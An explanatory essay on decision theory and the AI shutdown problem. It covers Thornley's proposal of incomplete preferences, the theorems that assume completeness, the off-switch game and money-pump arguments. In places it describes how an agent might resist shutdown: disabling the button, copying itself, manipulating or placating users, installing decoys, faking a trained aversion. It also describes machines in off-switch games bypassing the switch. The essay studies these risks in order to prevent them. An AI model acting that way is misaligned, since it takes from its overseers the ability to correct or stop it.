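# Incomplete preferences as a way around shutdown and coherence theorems

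## What incomplete preferences are and why they might help

In decision theory, an agent has incomplete preferences if there are two options that it neither ranks nor regards as exactly equal. The standard theory excludes such agents by assuming that an agent can compare any two options. With a few further assumptions, it follows that the agent behaves as if it were maximising a single number, its utility. Many people do not fit that description. Someone choosing between a career in law and a career in music may find neither better, and may still find neither better if the law career paid slightly more.

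AI safety researchers became interested in incomplete preferences because of the shutdown problem, which is the problem of building an artificial agent that pursues goals competently but still lets people switch it off. An agent can achieve most goals more easily if it keeps running, so a capable agent may have a motive to resist shutdown. Several theorems make this worry precise, but they assume that the agent's preferences are complete. In *The Shutdown Problem*, the philosopher Thornley proposes dropping that assumption and training agents whose preferences are incomplete in specific ways, so that it doesn't matter to them when they are shut down.

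### Ties and gaps

Thornley uses "preference" as shorthand for reliable choice. An agent prefers X to Y if it would reliably choose X over Y, and it lacks a preference if it would sometimes choose X and sometimes Y. The options can be single actions, trajectories (possible complete runs of the agent up to shutdown), or lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes). A certain outcome counts as a lottery that gives that outcome probability 1.

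An agent can lack a preference between two options in two ways. It is indifferent if any improvement or worsening of either option would give it a preference. For example, you might not mind which of two envelopes you get if each contains three dollar bills, but if one had a fourth bill, you would choose it every time. An agent has a preferential gap if its lack of preference would survive some small improvement or worsening of one of the options.

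*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) gives an everyday example about ice cream. On Monday, a customer choosing between pistachio and mint might pick either. On Tuesday, the shop has chocolate chips, and the customer might still pick either pistachio or mint with chips. On Wednesday, the pistachio has run out, and the customer always picks mint with chips over plain mint. Wednesday's choice shows that the customer considers the chips an improvement, but adding them on Tuesday did not make the customer always pick mint over pistachio. The customer therefore has a preferential gap between the two flavors.

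No assignment of one number to each flavour can describe this customer, if a higher number is to mean a preference and equal numbers a lack of one:

u(pistachio) = u(mint) and u(pistachio) = u(mint with chips), so u(mint) = u(mint with chips).
But the customer prefers the chips, so u(mint with chips) > u(mint).

Thornley's verdict is that the fault lies with the representation, since the trio itself is mundane.

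The customer's gap is limited in size. If the mint has raisins added, pistachio becomes the better option, at least for Thornley. Thornley wants an artificial agent to have unlimited gaps, so that however much better or worse one run becomes, the agent still lacks a preference between it and a run that ends at a different time. Thornley sees no reason why gaps should have a maximum size if they are possible at all. That seems logically right, but the human examples support only gaps of limited size.

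### The axioms, the theorem and the word "coherence"

Completeness is the condition that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. This is a substantive claim about how the agent would respond if one option were slightly improved, though it can look true by definition because the agent has to choose something and any wavering could be called indifference. *There are no coherence theorems* explains that an agent that flips a coin between two options may be indifferent or may have a preferential gap, and only a small improvement to one option reveals which. An indifferent agent would then prefer the improved option, while an agent with a gap could still lack a preference.

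Three more conditions usually accompany completeness. Transitivity requires that an agent that likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, also likes X at least as much as Z. Independence requires that a preference between two lotteries stay the same when both are mixed in the same proportion with a third. For example, someone who prefers a week in Rome to a week in Oslo should also prefer a coin flip between Rome and staying home to a coin flip between Oslo and staying home. Continuity rules out options so good or so bad that no probability is small enough to make them negligible.

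John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that these four axioms hold of an agent if and only if it ranks lotteries by expected utility. In the notation of Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, there is then a function u from outcomes to real numbers such that the agent likes lottery X at least as much as lottery Y exactly when

Σ u(o)·p_X(o) ≥ Σ u(o)·p_Y(o),

where p_X(o) is the probability of outcome o in lottery X. The "only if" half matters here. An agent with a single gap does not maximise expected utility in this sense, however orderly the rest of its preferences. But the theorem is silent on whether anything bad happens to such an agent.

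In AI safety, a "coherence theorem" usually means a theorem showing that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless its choices can be represented as maximising expected utility. One strategy dominates another if it is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. *There are no coherence theorems* argues that none of the theorems usually given this name shows that. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not involve domination. The Complete Class Theorem from statistics does, but it assumes completeness and transitivity. Money-pump arguments, which try to show that violating an axiom leads to avoidable losses, are not theorems, because they need contestable assumptions about how an agent chooses over time.

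One could reply that money pumps establish completeness and transitivity, and that using both as premises of the Complete Class Theorem gives a coherence theorem of sorts. That is fair, but the argument then depends entirely on the money pump for completeness. The same essay points out that Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three axioms also assume completeness. So whether to call the result a coherence theorem matters less than whether an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid being exploited.

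### Where the idea of dropping completeness comes from

Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves called it "very dubious" whether the completeness axiom was an appropriate idealisation. *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Aumann, 1962) develops a parallel theory that drops it. Aumann thought the other axioms are inaccurate as descriptions of real people but acceptable as ideals, whereas completeness is hard to accept even as an ideal. A person will never face some choices, and others are too complicated to judge honestly. Aumann also imagined a person who prefers cocoa to a lottery with a 75% chance of coffee and a 25% chance of tea, prefers the lottery when the odds are reversed, and declines to name the exact odds at which the two would balance. It isn't obvious that declining is irrational.

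Gustafsson has a good reply to the worry about choices that never come up. On this account, completeness requires only a disposition to rank two options if one were to compare them, much as a calculator can add any two numbers without storing every sum. The cocoa drinker is a harder case, someone who has already compared the options and still has no exact point at which they balance.

Aumann's theory keeps a utility function, but a weaker one. If the agent prefers x to y, then u(x) > u(y), but a higher utility doesn't imply a preference. Many different functions fit the same agent. In a correction to *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1964) reported that one of the original theorems was false as stated. He fixed it by either restricting it to preferences defined by a finite number of linear functions or strengthening an assumption akin to Continuity.

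Later work replaced the single utility function with a set of them. Suppose the ice cream customer scores the flavours for richness (pistachio 3, mint with chips 2, mint 1) and for freshness (mint with chips 3, mint 2, pistachio 1), and prefers one flavour to another only when both scores agree. The customer then prefers mint with chips to mint. Pistachio is richer but less fresh than either mint, so the customer has no preference between it and either of them, and adding chips doesn't change that. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2001), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, proved that preferences over lotteries that satisfy the standard axioms other than completeness can be represented by a set of utility functions, under a mild condition on the space of prizes. Nau (2006), in *The shape of incomplete preferences*, extended the approach to agents who must also supply their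 own probabilities. The representation is then a set of pairs, each with a probability distribution and a utility function. An agent's preferences can therefore have gaps and still be regular, because they follow several standards with no exchange rate between them.

Philosophers reached similar ideas by thinking about value. Joseph Raz compared a successful career as a lawyer with one as a clarinettist. Neither seems better, but they don't seem equally good either, because slightly improving the legal career would not make it better than the musical one. Ruth Chang named this the Small Improvement Argument. Versions about preference are older, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* lists Leonard Savage, Howard Raiffa (by way of Duncan Luce) and Ronald de Sousa among the argument's sources. Chang thinks the two careers can still be compared because they stand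 in a fourth relation, "on a par", alongside better, worse and equal. Others, including John Broome, think it is vague which of the usual three relations holds. An engineer who wants an agent with gaps in its preferences need not settle these disputes about what is good.

### The doubt that anyone has a gap

Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2021) make the most radical objection in *Consequences of comparability*, arguing that all agents, even irrational ones, have complete preferences. Their argument relies on a principle about comparative words that they defend in *The case for comparability* (2022). It holds that if two things can be assessed for some quality, then either one has more of it or they have it equally. Anyone who grants that Grana Padano isn't as good as Parmesan, for example, seems bound to grant that Parmesan is better. They also hold that to prefer x to y is simply to like x more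 than y. "She likes the vanilla more, but she doesn't prefer it" sounds like a contradiction, and the natural way to express a preference in Finnish or Mandarin is to talk of liking one thing more. Together, these claims imply that the ice cream customer must like pistachio more than mint, less than mint, or exactly as much.

Dorr and colleagues respond to the evidence from the shop by saying that people do not always know their own preferences, and that a customer who can't detect a preference concludes that there isn't one.

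Many philosophers reject the principle about comparatives, usually because qualities such as goodness or cleverness have several dimensions and no fixed rule for weighing them. For example, if Smith is slower-witted than Jones but much better at mathematical problems, it is far from clear that there must be a fact about who is cleverer. *In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlsson 2024) responds to the arguments against incomparability that rely on the premise that if x is good and y is not, x is better than y. This response concerns value, so even if it succeeds, it does not by itself show that there are gaps in preference.

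This matters less for the proposal about AI than one might expect, because Thornley uses "preference" as a technical term for choice behaviour, and Dorr and colleagues accept that gaps look possible on a purely behavioural definition. They doubt that any ordinary psychological word has such a definition. They also suggest that a behaviourist would do better to say that an agent prefers whichever option it is *more* disposed to choose and is indifferent when the dispositions are equal. On that account, preferences are complete.

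But suppose a machine picks pistachio over mint half the time, picks pistachio over mint with chips half the time, and always picks mint with chips over plain mint. On the graded definition, it is indifferent between pistachio and each kind of mint, yet it prefers mint with chips to plain mint, which violates transitivity. The machine now violates transitivity instead of completeness, and still no utility function fits its choices. It behaves the same way under either description, and its behaviour is what matters for shutdown.

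### Keeping what it has, or choosing at random

A definition of a gap in terms of choice must also specify what the agent does when it faces one. In one answer, which Thornley finds in work by the economist Truman Bewley and by the AI safety researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell, the agent keeps what it has unless it can trade for something it prefers. In Thornley's own answer, the agent chooses between the options at random.

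The difference shows up when there is more than one choice. Suppose a customer has a cone of mint with chips, and the shop offers to swap it for pistachio, then to swap the pistachio for plain mint. A customer who keeps what they have refuses the first swap. A customer who chooses at random may accept both and end up with plain mint, which is worse than what they started with. But keeping what they have makes the result depend on the starting point. A customer who starts with plain mint will trade it for mint with chips but never for pistachio.

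Thornley objects to the keeping rule because many menus have no obvious status quo. An agent choosing among three new plans, for example, isn't already holding any of them. Random choice needs no such default, and an experimenter can observe it by repeating the same choice many times and counting the results. But it is unclear how random the choice has to be. Thornley's 2025 definition contrasts deterministic choice with stochastic choice. Read strictly, it implies that an agent that picks one option 99 times in 100 lacks a preference, which few people watching that agent would say. Results about agents that follow the keeping rule do not automatically apply to agents that choose randomly, and some of the disagreement over whether gaps are safe or stable comes from writers considering different kinds of agent.

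### What a stable escape would require

Dropping completeness gets an agent out from under the theorems. Whether it is a good way out depends on three tests.

The agent must avoid self-defeating choices. If it can be led, step by step, to an outcome it likes less than one it could have had, then it is flawed by its own standards, and its designers or the agent itself would have a reason to change it. This test is fair only if the agent knows in advance which choices it will face, since any agent can end up with a worse outcome through ignorance.

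The gaps in the agent's preferences must also persist. An agent that plans ahead might notice that the gaps expose it to losses and fill them in. Training for competence might also fill them in without the agent deciding to. Or the agent might never revise a preference but follow a rule for avoiding losses that makes it act, over a long run of choices, as if its preferences were complete. This requirement can therefore conflict with the need to avoid self-defeating choices, because whatever protects the agent from losses may also remove the gaps or their effect on its behavior.

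Finally, an agent with gaps in its preferences must be useful as well as allow shutdown. If it had no preferences, it would have no reason to resist shutdown, but it would be useless because it would choose its actions at random. It needs firm preferences about how well it does its work, but none that would lead it to spend effort delaying or hastening shutdown. Thornley requires both usefulness and allowing shutdown because, if the only agents that allow shutdown are poor workers, some developer may build a useful one that doesn't allow it.

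## Shutdown theorems that assume completeness

*Corrigibility*, a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and three colleagues, gave the shutdown problem its standard form. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists the paper's four conditions for a "corrigible" agent. Such an agent tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, doesn't manipulate or deceive them, tends to repair safety measures that break, and preserves their ability to correct it as the system evolves.

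Thornley asks for less in a 2024 paper for decision theorists. The agent should shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, should not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and should otherwise pursue its goals competently. Thornley rules out causing the pressing because an agent that wanted to be off could behave badly enough to alarm people into pressing the button, which would make it a poor worker.

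The shutdown problem doesn't arise for systems like MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which doesn't know that people could shut it down and couldn't stop them if it did. Thornley is concerned with agents that understand their situation and can interfere with shutdown, for instance by disabling the switch or copying themselves to another server. Whether such an agent shuts down depends partly on its preferences. Soares and colleagues had already proved that agents that maximise expected utility often have an incentive to cause the shutdown button to be pressed or to prevent it. Thornley's three theorems cover a wider class of agents and specify when those agents will act on the incentive.

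### Preventing, leaving or causing

In Thornley's basic case, the agent faces a choice that affects only the probability that someone presses the button. If the agent chooses Leave, it expects a press with probability g. Prevent lowers that probability to f, and Cause raises it to h. The agent's prospects given a press are the same whichever option it chose, and so are its prospects given no press.

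The First Theorem connects the agent's preferences about the button to the agent's behavior. The Second concerns how many such preferences a useful agent will have, and the Third concerns what it will give up to act on them. Together, the theorems use nine conditions.

| Condition | What it requires of the agent | Theorems |
|---|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | Its preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on what else is on offer | First, Second, Third |
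| Transitivity | Its rankings chain together, from X through Y to Z | First, Second, Third |
| Backward Induction | It predicts what it would choose at the next step and uses the prediction to judge its present options | First |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | It doesn't mind, for its own sake, whether it tried to interfere with the button | First |
| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | Shifting probability between two prospects it is indifferent between leaves it indifferent | First |
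| Better Chances | It prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of getting X instead of Y | First |
| Completeness | It has no preferential gaps | Second, Third |
| Pareto Indifference | It is indifferent between runs that achieve the same at every step and end at the same time | Third |
| Patience | It will give up some success now for enough success later | Third |

The First Theorem implies that an agent that meets the six relevant conditions will reliably choose Prevent if it prefers what it expects to get with the button unpressed, and Cause if it prefers what it expects after a press. Suppose an agent values shutting down now at 10 and carrying on at 11, and thinks there is a 90% chance that people will press the button if it does nothing. Leave is then worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 11 = 10.1. If Prevent cuts the chance of a press to 10%, it is worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 11 = 10.9.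 The agent doesn't need numerical values for the theorem to apply, because Better Chances alone gives it a reason to shift probability towards whatever it prefers.

This proof doesn't assume completeness and explicitly allows for agents with gaps in their preferences. So an agent with incomplete preferences can still resist shutdown whenever it has a preference about the button. When it has none, Better Chances implies that it also has no preference among Leave, Prevent and Cause, so if it picks at random, it will sometimes pick Prevent. Thornley answers that interfering with the button always has at least a small disadvantage in practice, but it takes further argument to show that a small disadvantage would decide the choice of an agent with gaps.

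### One extra dollar

The Second Theorem is where completeness comes in. Thornley gives a simple version about an agent that makes money. Take a short run s, a long run l in which the agent makes $1, and an improved long run l⁺ in which it makes $2. A useful agent must prefer l⁺ to l. Now suppose that it lacks a preference between s and l, which is what its designers would like:

1. By Completeness, the lack of preference between s and l is indifference.
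2. The agent prefers l⁺ to l.
3. By Transitivity, it prefers l⁺ to s.

The extra dollar makes the agent prefer the longer run, l⁺, to the shorter one, s. If the agent gets l⁺ when nobody presses the button and s when somebody does, then by the First Theorem it chooses Prevent. Making the agent indifferent between s and l⁺ instead doesn't help, because it then prefers s to l, and it chooses Cause when it would get l if nobody pressed the button.

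Designers would need to put the agent in a position that Thornley calls a knife edge. The agent is neutral about shutdown only when the short run and the long run are exactly equally good, and any change to either one makes it prefer one to the other. The steps after step 1 don't apply to an agent with a gap between s and l. It can prefer l⁺ to l and still have no preference between l⁺ and s, as the ice cream customer had none between pistachio and either kind of mint.

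Thornley uses an example to illustrate how rarely an agent with complete preferences would be balanced. The agent can discover from zero to five facts in either a short run or a long one, and it prefers more facts to fewer when the runs are the same length. Each short run can tie with at most one long run and vice versa, so the agent must have a preference in at least 30 of the 36 pairings of a short run with a long one. An agent that cared only about the number of facts would have exactly 6 ties, and it would resist shutdown to discover four facts instead of three. Thornley admits that real agents wouldn't have such tidy rankings, but the more finely an agent discriminates between runs of the same length, the more preferences it must have between runs of different lengths.

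One might hope that these preferences would be too weak to matter, since time spent on the button is time away from work. The Third Theorem is Thornley's reply. Write a run as the number of facts found at each step, ending with "shutdown". A reasonably patient agent would rather find 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first. Suppose also that it sees no difference between shutting down at once and idling for a step first. Then

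⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ ≻ ⟨50, 0, shutdown⟩ ~ ⟨50, shutdown⟩,

where ≻ marks a preference and ~ indifference. By Transitivity, the agent would give up 50 facts now to avoid shutting down at the second step, and it could put the resources behind those 50 facts into protecting itself. In the general proof, Completeness guarantees that the agent either prefers one of two runs of different lengths or is indifferent between them, and Thornley shows that in every case it will sacrifice something to delay shutdown or to hasten it. The more patient it is, the more it will sacrifice. An agent with a gap between runs of different lengths keeps the first preference in the chain, which is between runs of the same length, and lacks the indifference that follows.

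### Which premise to give up

If an agent that meets all the conditions will interfere with the shutdown button, then designers who want to be sure it won't must make it violate at least one of them. The theorems don't establish that this should be Completeness, so the case for dropping it depends partly on reasons for keeping the others.

Some of those conditions are easy to keep. An agent that violated Backward Induction wouldn't think even one step ahead, and Better Chances seems to be a minimum requirement for acting sensibly under uncertainty. Designers could perhaps train an agent to violate Transitivity, but Thornley doesn't see how that would keep it from resisting shutdown. The Second Theorem wouldn't apply to an agent that hardly discriminated between outcomes, but such an agent would be of little use.

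Impatience is a more serious candidate. Developers could reward an agent less for later successes, so that it cares less about surviving to achieve them. But an agent with minimal patience is of little use, and the more patient it is, the more it will sacrifice to interfere with shutdown. The approach works only if people can ensure that interfering requires a greater sacrifice than the agent is willing to make.

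In 2015, Stuart Armstrong proposed adding a correcting term to the agent's utility function that always offsets the difference in expected utility between the button being pressed and not, so the agent stays indifferent. The proposal violates Option Set Independence. Thornley thinks the idea has some promise, though Soares and colleagues found several ways such agents still fail to be safely interruptible. Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson, by contrast, argue that an agent that wants to be shut down could be useful.

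In the 2024 paper, Thornley gives Completeness one sentence, as work in progress, and concludes that a quick look found no condition that designers clearly could drop and would clearly gain by dropping. Later papers made the positive case for dropping Completeness. That case has to show more than some incompleteness in the agent's preferences, because a machine with a preference gap between two flavours of ice cream violates Completeness but might resist shutdown as much as any other. The gaps need to lie between runs of different lengths, as they do under Thornley's later condition, POST.

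That leaves Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation. Why not build an agent that minds interfering with its off switch?

### An agent that listens

Thorstad objects that the First Theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to do anything. A request can change what an agent prefers. Thorstad's dog, for example, would rather eat something revolting it has picked up on a walk, but once told to drop it, the dog prefers to drop it. To model a real shutdown, Thorstad argues, one should add an earlier stage at which a human may send a request, and then see what the agent prefers after receiving one.

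An agent may change its beliefs when people urgently want to switch it off, because their urgency is evidence that carrying on would end badly. If the agent cares about the damage, it may then prefer to be off. The First Theorem still holds for this agent, which now chooses Cause. Thorstad is happy with that result, having dropped the ban on causing shutdown and narrowed the problem to cases where the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe.

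The agent may also care about honouring requests. If so, it isn't indifferent between ignoring a request and complying with it in otherwise identical runs. It therefore violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, and the theorem doesn't apply to it. On either account, the agent can have complete preferences, including a strong preference for staying on when nobody objects, and still not resist shutdown.

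This seems right about what the theorem establishes. The theorem shows what an agent that allows shutdown would have to be like, and an agent that cares about requests fits that description. It doesn't by itself show that agents that allow shutdown are hard to build. Thornley treats the condition as a natural one to give up, and he argues separately that developers couldn't rely on having trained an agent that violates it.

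If developers penalise an agent for blocking access to the shutdown button until it stops, they may have taught it a general aversion to interfering, or only to avoid the particular methods they penalised. In the second case, it could still hide its bad behaviour, talk people out of pressing the button, install a decoy, or build a copy of itself that doesn't respond to the real button. Thornley thinks this narrow lesson is a real possibility because "interfering" has no simple definition. Avoiding shutdown by manipulating a user counts as interfering but avoiding it by pleasing the user doesn't, and the difference depends on what people want. Even a general aversion might be too weak, holding throughout training but giving way when the agent meets an unprecedented opportunity. An agent that already had other goals might also fake the aversion so that developers wouldn't train it to have a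 real one. According to Thornley, nobody understands the insides of these systems well enough to rule out such cases.

These doubts apply to Thorstad's agents too. The agent that updates its beliefs will want to stop only if what alarms people is also bad according to its own preferences. A machine that cares only about paperclips may learn nothing relevant to its goal from hearing that its plans horrify everyone.

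Thorstad has two replies. The first is that the argument needs an agent that would cause an existential catastrophe after an emphatic warning, which is far more than an agent that doesn't always do what people want. Thorstad gives the example of a dog that sometimes disobeys its owner but isn't going to eat them. Thorstad also thinks that current systems generalise better than the pessimists assume, and gives evidence for this when discussing another theorem, by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár. They assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training. On that assumption, an agent that has learned not to steal garden snakes is no less likely than chance to steal an albino one. Real models, however, learn concepts such as theft and apply them to new cases.

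That is a good objection to Krakovna and Kramár's assumption. It is weaker against Thornley, who needs only that an agent's aversion to resisting shutdown could be narrow or fragile without developers being able to tell. They are partly applying different standards, since Thorstad asks whether anyone has shown that catastrophe is likely, and Thornley asks whether anyone could be confident that it isn't. Thornley treats training agents to do what people want as the first line of defence, training them to be averse to resisting shutdown as the second, and incomplete preferences as a third in case both fail. Thorstad also argues that this third line reduces performance too much.

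### The off-switch game

In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the off-switch game, a well-known formal model of an agent that, like Thorstad's, learns from a request. A machine considering an action on a human's behalf can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide whether to allow the action or switch the machine off. Both players receive the same payoff, but only the human knows what the action is worth.

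Suppose the machine assigns a 60% chance to the action being worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance to it being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the machine waits for the human to decide, a rational human will allow the good action and block the bad one, for an average of 0.6 × 10 = 6. The machine has complete preferences, and it leaves the switch alone because the human's decision reflects information the machine lacks.

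The machine's incentive to wait for the human weakens as it becomes more certain of the action's value. If it were certain that the action was worth 10, and the human pressed the switch by mistake one time in ten, waiting would be worth 9 on average and acting at once would be worth 10.

The original game also assumes that the human knows everything the machine knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped that assumption. In their main example, a human wants to delete some files and knows which version of the operating system the computer runs. The machine doesn't know the version, but it can see whether the code for the job is in a legacy or a modern format. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code pays as follows:

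| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always waits, the human's best policy is to allow the code on version 2.0 and block it on version 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 7/4 if the machine runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. So a machine that shares the human's goals exactly will sometimes bypass the switch, even when the human is perfectly rational.

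Garber and colleagues prove that the machine can always defer if the human knows everything it knows, or if it can report everything it has seen. Short of that, giving the human more information, or the machine more messages to send, can reduce deference. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the machine always waits if the human sees only the first digit of the version number, but waits for only one of two types of code if the human sees the whole number. In another example, letting the machine send one extra message takes it from always waiting to hardly ever waiting.

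In these games the human is better off when the machine bypasses them, because the two share payoffs. But people who see a machine skip the off switch can't easily tell whether it is serving them well or has the wrong goals.

### Gaps in the human's preferences

The off-switch game also gives the human complete preferences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) argues that this is a mistake. It recasts the game so that the human first sends the machine a set of choices, which the machine uses to estimate what the human values. As in the original game, a machine that is uncertain always does best to defer to a rational human, and a machine that is certain never does best to defer to a human who makes errors. In 1,000 simulated games with 30 noisy comparisons each, a machine working from a single best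 estimate, as a standard neural network would, never deferred.

Suppose that the human judges options by two standards and has no fixed rate of exchange between them. Someone deciding on refunds for a shop, for example, might care about both the cost and the returns policy. If the machine's developers insist on an answer every time, as they usually do when they collect preference data for language models, the human may weigh the standards a little differently on each occasion and pick x over y today and y over x tomorrow. The machine treats these reversals as errors, so a perfectly rational person appears unreliable, and a machine that ignores its own uncertainty will stop deferring. Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people say that they can't rank two options. The machine then learns two utility functions instead of one and counts an option as better only if it is better by both.

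They prove that, with a rational human, deferring is then never dominated. This is weaker than the original result, in which an uncertain machine did best to defer. A machine can have several undominated options and no reason to choose the safe one. Even the weaker claim seems to need a further assumption. Suppose that, relative to the status quo, a proposed act is equally likely to score +10 on the human's first standard and −1 on the second, or the reverse. The human in this model keeps the status quo unless the act is better on both standards, so the human will reject it either way, and deferring scores 0 on both. Acting at once scores 4.5 on average on each. A machine that averages the scores on each standard separately will rank acting above deferring on both, and won't defer.

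These gaps also have little to do with shutdown, which Benavoli and colleagues handle through priority. The machine ranks obeying the shutdown instruction above any amount of success at its task, and compares tasks only when obedience is equal. A large finite bonus for obedience wouldn't work, because enough tasks could outweigh it. Such a ranking violates Continuity, the axiom against options that matter infinitely more than others, but it can be complete, so it is another way around the theorems that keeps Completeness. However, it doesn't address what the machine does before the instruction, because in the model the human has already given it when the machine acts. A machine that obeys every shutdown instruction but otherwise wants to get on with its task still has a motive to stop people from giving that instruction, which is half of what Thornley's second requirement forbids.

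If the machine hesitates because it doesn't know what the human wants, more data will remove the hesitation and the motive to defer. But learning more would not close gaps that come from the human's own preferences. In one demonstration, Benavoli and colleagues' method recovered both of a simulated human's utility functions from 100 choices, up to changes of scale that don't affect the choices. A machine that learned such a person's preferences perfectly would have the same gaps, and would lose them only if the person did.

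But a machine that copies people's gaps in preference will have only the gaps people have, and people usually do care how long a machine runs. Someone who has sent a robot for coffee would prefer it to keep running until it gets back. The machine would therefore need its own gaps between runs of different lengths, whatever its users wanted. Thornley accepts that some gaps depend on uncertainty and would disappear with it, but thinks that others would remain. For example, a customer can know everything about two flavours of ice cream and still have no preference between them. Thornley plans to train the agent in situations where it already knows how long each available run will last and what that run will achieve, so that nothing more it could learn would settle the choice.

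## The money pump against incomplete preferences

An agent with gaps in its preferences fails the first of the three tests if someone who knows its preferences can lead it into a loss it could have foreseen. The usual method is a money pump, a series of choices that leaves the agent with something worse, by its own preferences, than it could have had. The simplest pump against incomplete preferences takes two swaps. Thornley's 2023 essay *There are no coherence theorems* credits it to Ruth Chang, and Gustafsson calls it the single-souring pump. A souring of an option is a copy that is certainly worse in one respect the agent cares about and otherwise the same.

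### Two swaps

The agent starts with A. It could also end up with B, or with A−, which is a souring of A. Its preferences are

A ≻ A−,  A ∥ B,  B ∥ A−,

where ≻ marks a preference and ∥ a preferential gap. For the ice cream customer, A is mint with chips, A− is plain mint and B is pistachio. The customer knows from the start that the shop will make two offers:

```
Offer 1: swap mint with chips for pistachio?
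 ├─ no  → ends with mint with chips (A)
 └─ yes → Offer 2: swap pistachio for plain mint?
           ├─ no  → ends with pistachio (B)
           └─ yes → ends with plain mint (A−)
```

The customer has no preference between mint with chips and pistachio, or between pistachio and plain mint, so they can accept or refuse either offer without going against a preference. But if they accept both, they end up with plain mint after starting with mint with chips, which they prefer.

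The pump can't hurt a customer who keeps what they have, but it threatens agents like Thornley's, which choose at random. A customer who flips a fair coin at each offer ends up with mint with chips half the time, pistachio a quarter of the time and plain mint a quarter of the time.

The customer can be exploited because the gap between pistachio and mint with chips remains when the chips are removed. If the customer were indifferent between pistachio and mint with chips, they would prefer pistachio to plain mint and would refuse the second swap. Gustafsson points out that relabelling all of an expected utility maximiser's ties as gaps would not make them any easier to exploit.

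### Pumps that force and pumps that only permit

Gustafsson's book opens with a different kind of money pump. A university offers someone a full professorship at $5,000, but an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000 are also available. They prefer full professor to associate and associate to assistant, because each step up in rank lowers the pay only slightly. But they prefer assistant to full professor, because the difference in pay between those two is large. The dean charges $20 for each change of contract. After three changes, each to a contract they prefer, they have the original contract back and are $60 poorer.

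Someone who knew the dean's whole scheme in advance would change to the assistant professorship and stop there. But the dean can get around this by asking for the money first. The person is offered the full professorship now for $20. If they refuse, they can take the associate professorship, and if they refuse that too, they choose between assistant and full professor. They foresee that they would choose assistant at the last stage, so they would take associate at the middle stage. At the start, they are therefore choosing between associate professor and full professor less $20, and they pay. They could have had the full professorship for nothing by refusing the first two offers and choosing it at the end.

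That is a forcing pump, because the person's preferences require the losing step even though the person plans ahead. The ice cream pump is non-forcing, because the customer's preferences only permit each swap. Gustafsson concedes that non-forcing pumps are poor ways to exploit someone. The shop may only have traded a pistachio cone for one with mint and chips, which it may have had no reason to want.

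A designer should still worry about non-forcing pumps, since an agent that sometimes throws away value for no reason isn't very competent. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) calls an agent unexploitable if it is immune to forcing pumps, and opportunistic if it is immune to non-forcing ones.

### Three ways of choosing over time

Whether the customer risks ending up with plain mint depends on how they make a series of choices. Decision theorists usually distinguish three ways, which they call naive, sophisticated and resolute.

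A naive chooser looks at every outcome they could still reach, picks an acceptable one and takes the first step towards it, without asking whether they will follow through. At the first offer, mint with chips and pistachio are both acceptable, and plain mint isn't, because mint with chips is better. So the customer may swap, intending to stop at pistachio. But at the second offer, mint with chips is no longer available. Pistachio and plain mint are now both acceptable, so the customer may take the plain mint.

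A sophisticated chooser predicts their later choices and takes the predictions into account now. The professor used this method, called backward induction, to see through the dean's first scheme. It works less well for the ice cream customer, whose preferences don't determine what they would do at the second offer. They need a further rule for dealing with a later choice that their preferences leave open.

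A resolute chooser picks a plan at the start and sticks to it. The acceptable plans are to refuse the first swap, or to accept it and refuse the second. Either way, the customer never gets plain mint.

Resolute choice is controversial mainly because it can require people to carry out a plan even when they would now prefer something else. But in the ice cream pump, the customer who planned to stop at pistachio doesn't prefer plain mint when the second offer comes, so sticking to the plan doesn't go against any preference.

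### Gustafsson's case for caution

Gustafsson wants to show that rationality requires complete preferences, and a non-forcing pump isn't enough for that. He first argues that a rational customer would refuse the first swap, and then builds a longer pump that exploits this caution. The argument for caution has four premises:

- Irrationality of Single Sourings: someone who knows what is coming and makes both swaps has made an irrational series of choices.
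- Rational Decomposition: if a series of choices is irrational, and the person's beliefs and preferences are not, then at least one of the choices is irrational.
- Decision-Tree Separability: whether a choice is rational depends only on what the person can still reach from that point.
- Future-Choice Independence: whether a choice is rational doesn't depend on what the person will in fact choose later.

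The first two premises imply that a customer who makes both swaps has made at least one irrational choice, unless the fault lies in their beliefs or preferences. Separability implies that the second swap isn't irrational, because the customer can no longer get mint with chips and has no preference between the two remaining flavours, so the first swap must be. Future-Choice Independence then implies that the first swap is irrational even for a customer who stops at pistachio.

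The conclusion is a rule of precaution. Suppose you can either take X or move on to a choice between a souring of X and some Y that you don't prefer to that souring. If you know all this, you should take X. Gustafsson also gives a shorter argument for this rule, that moving on can't get you anything you prefer to X and might get you something worse.

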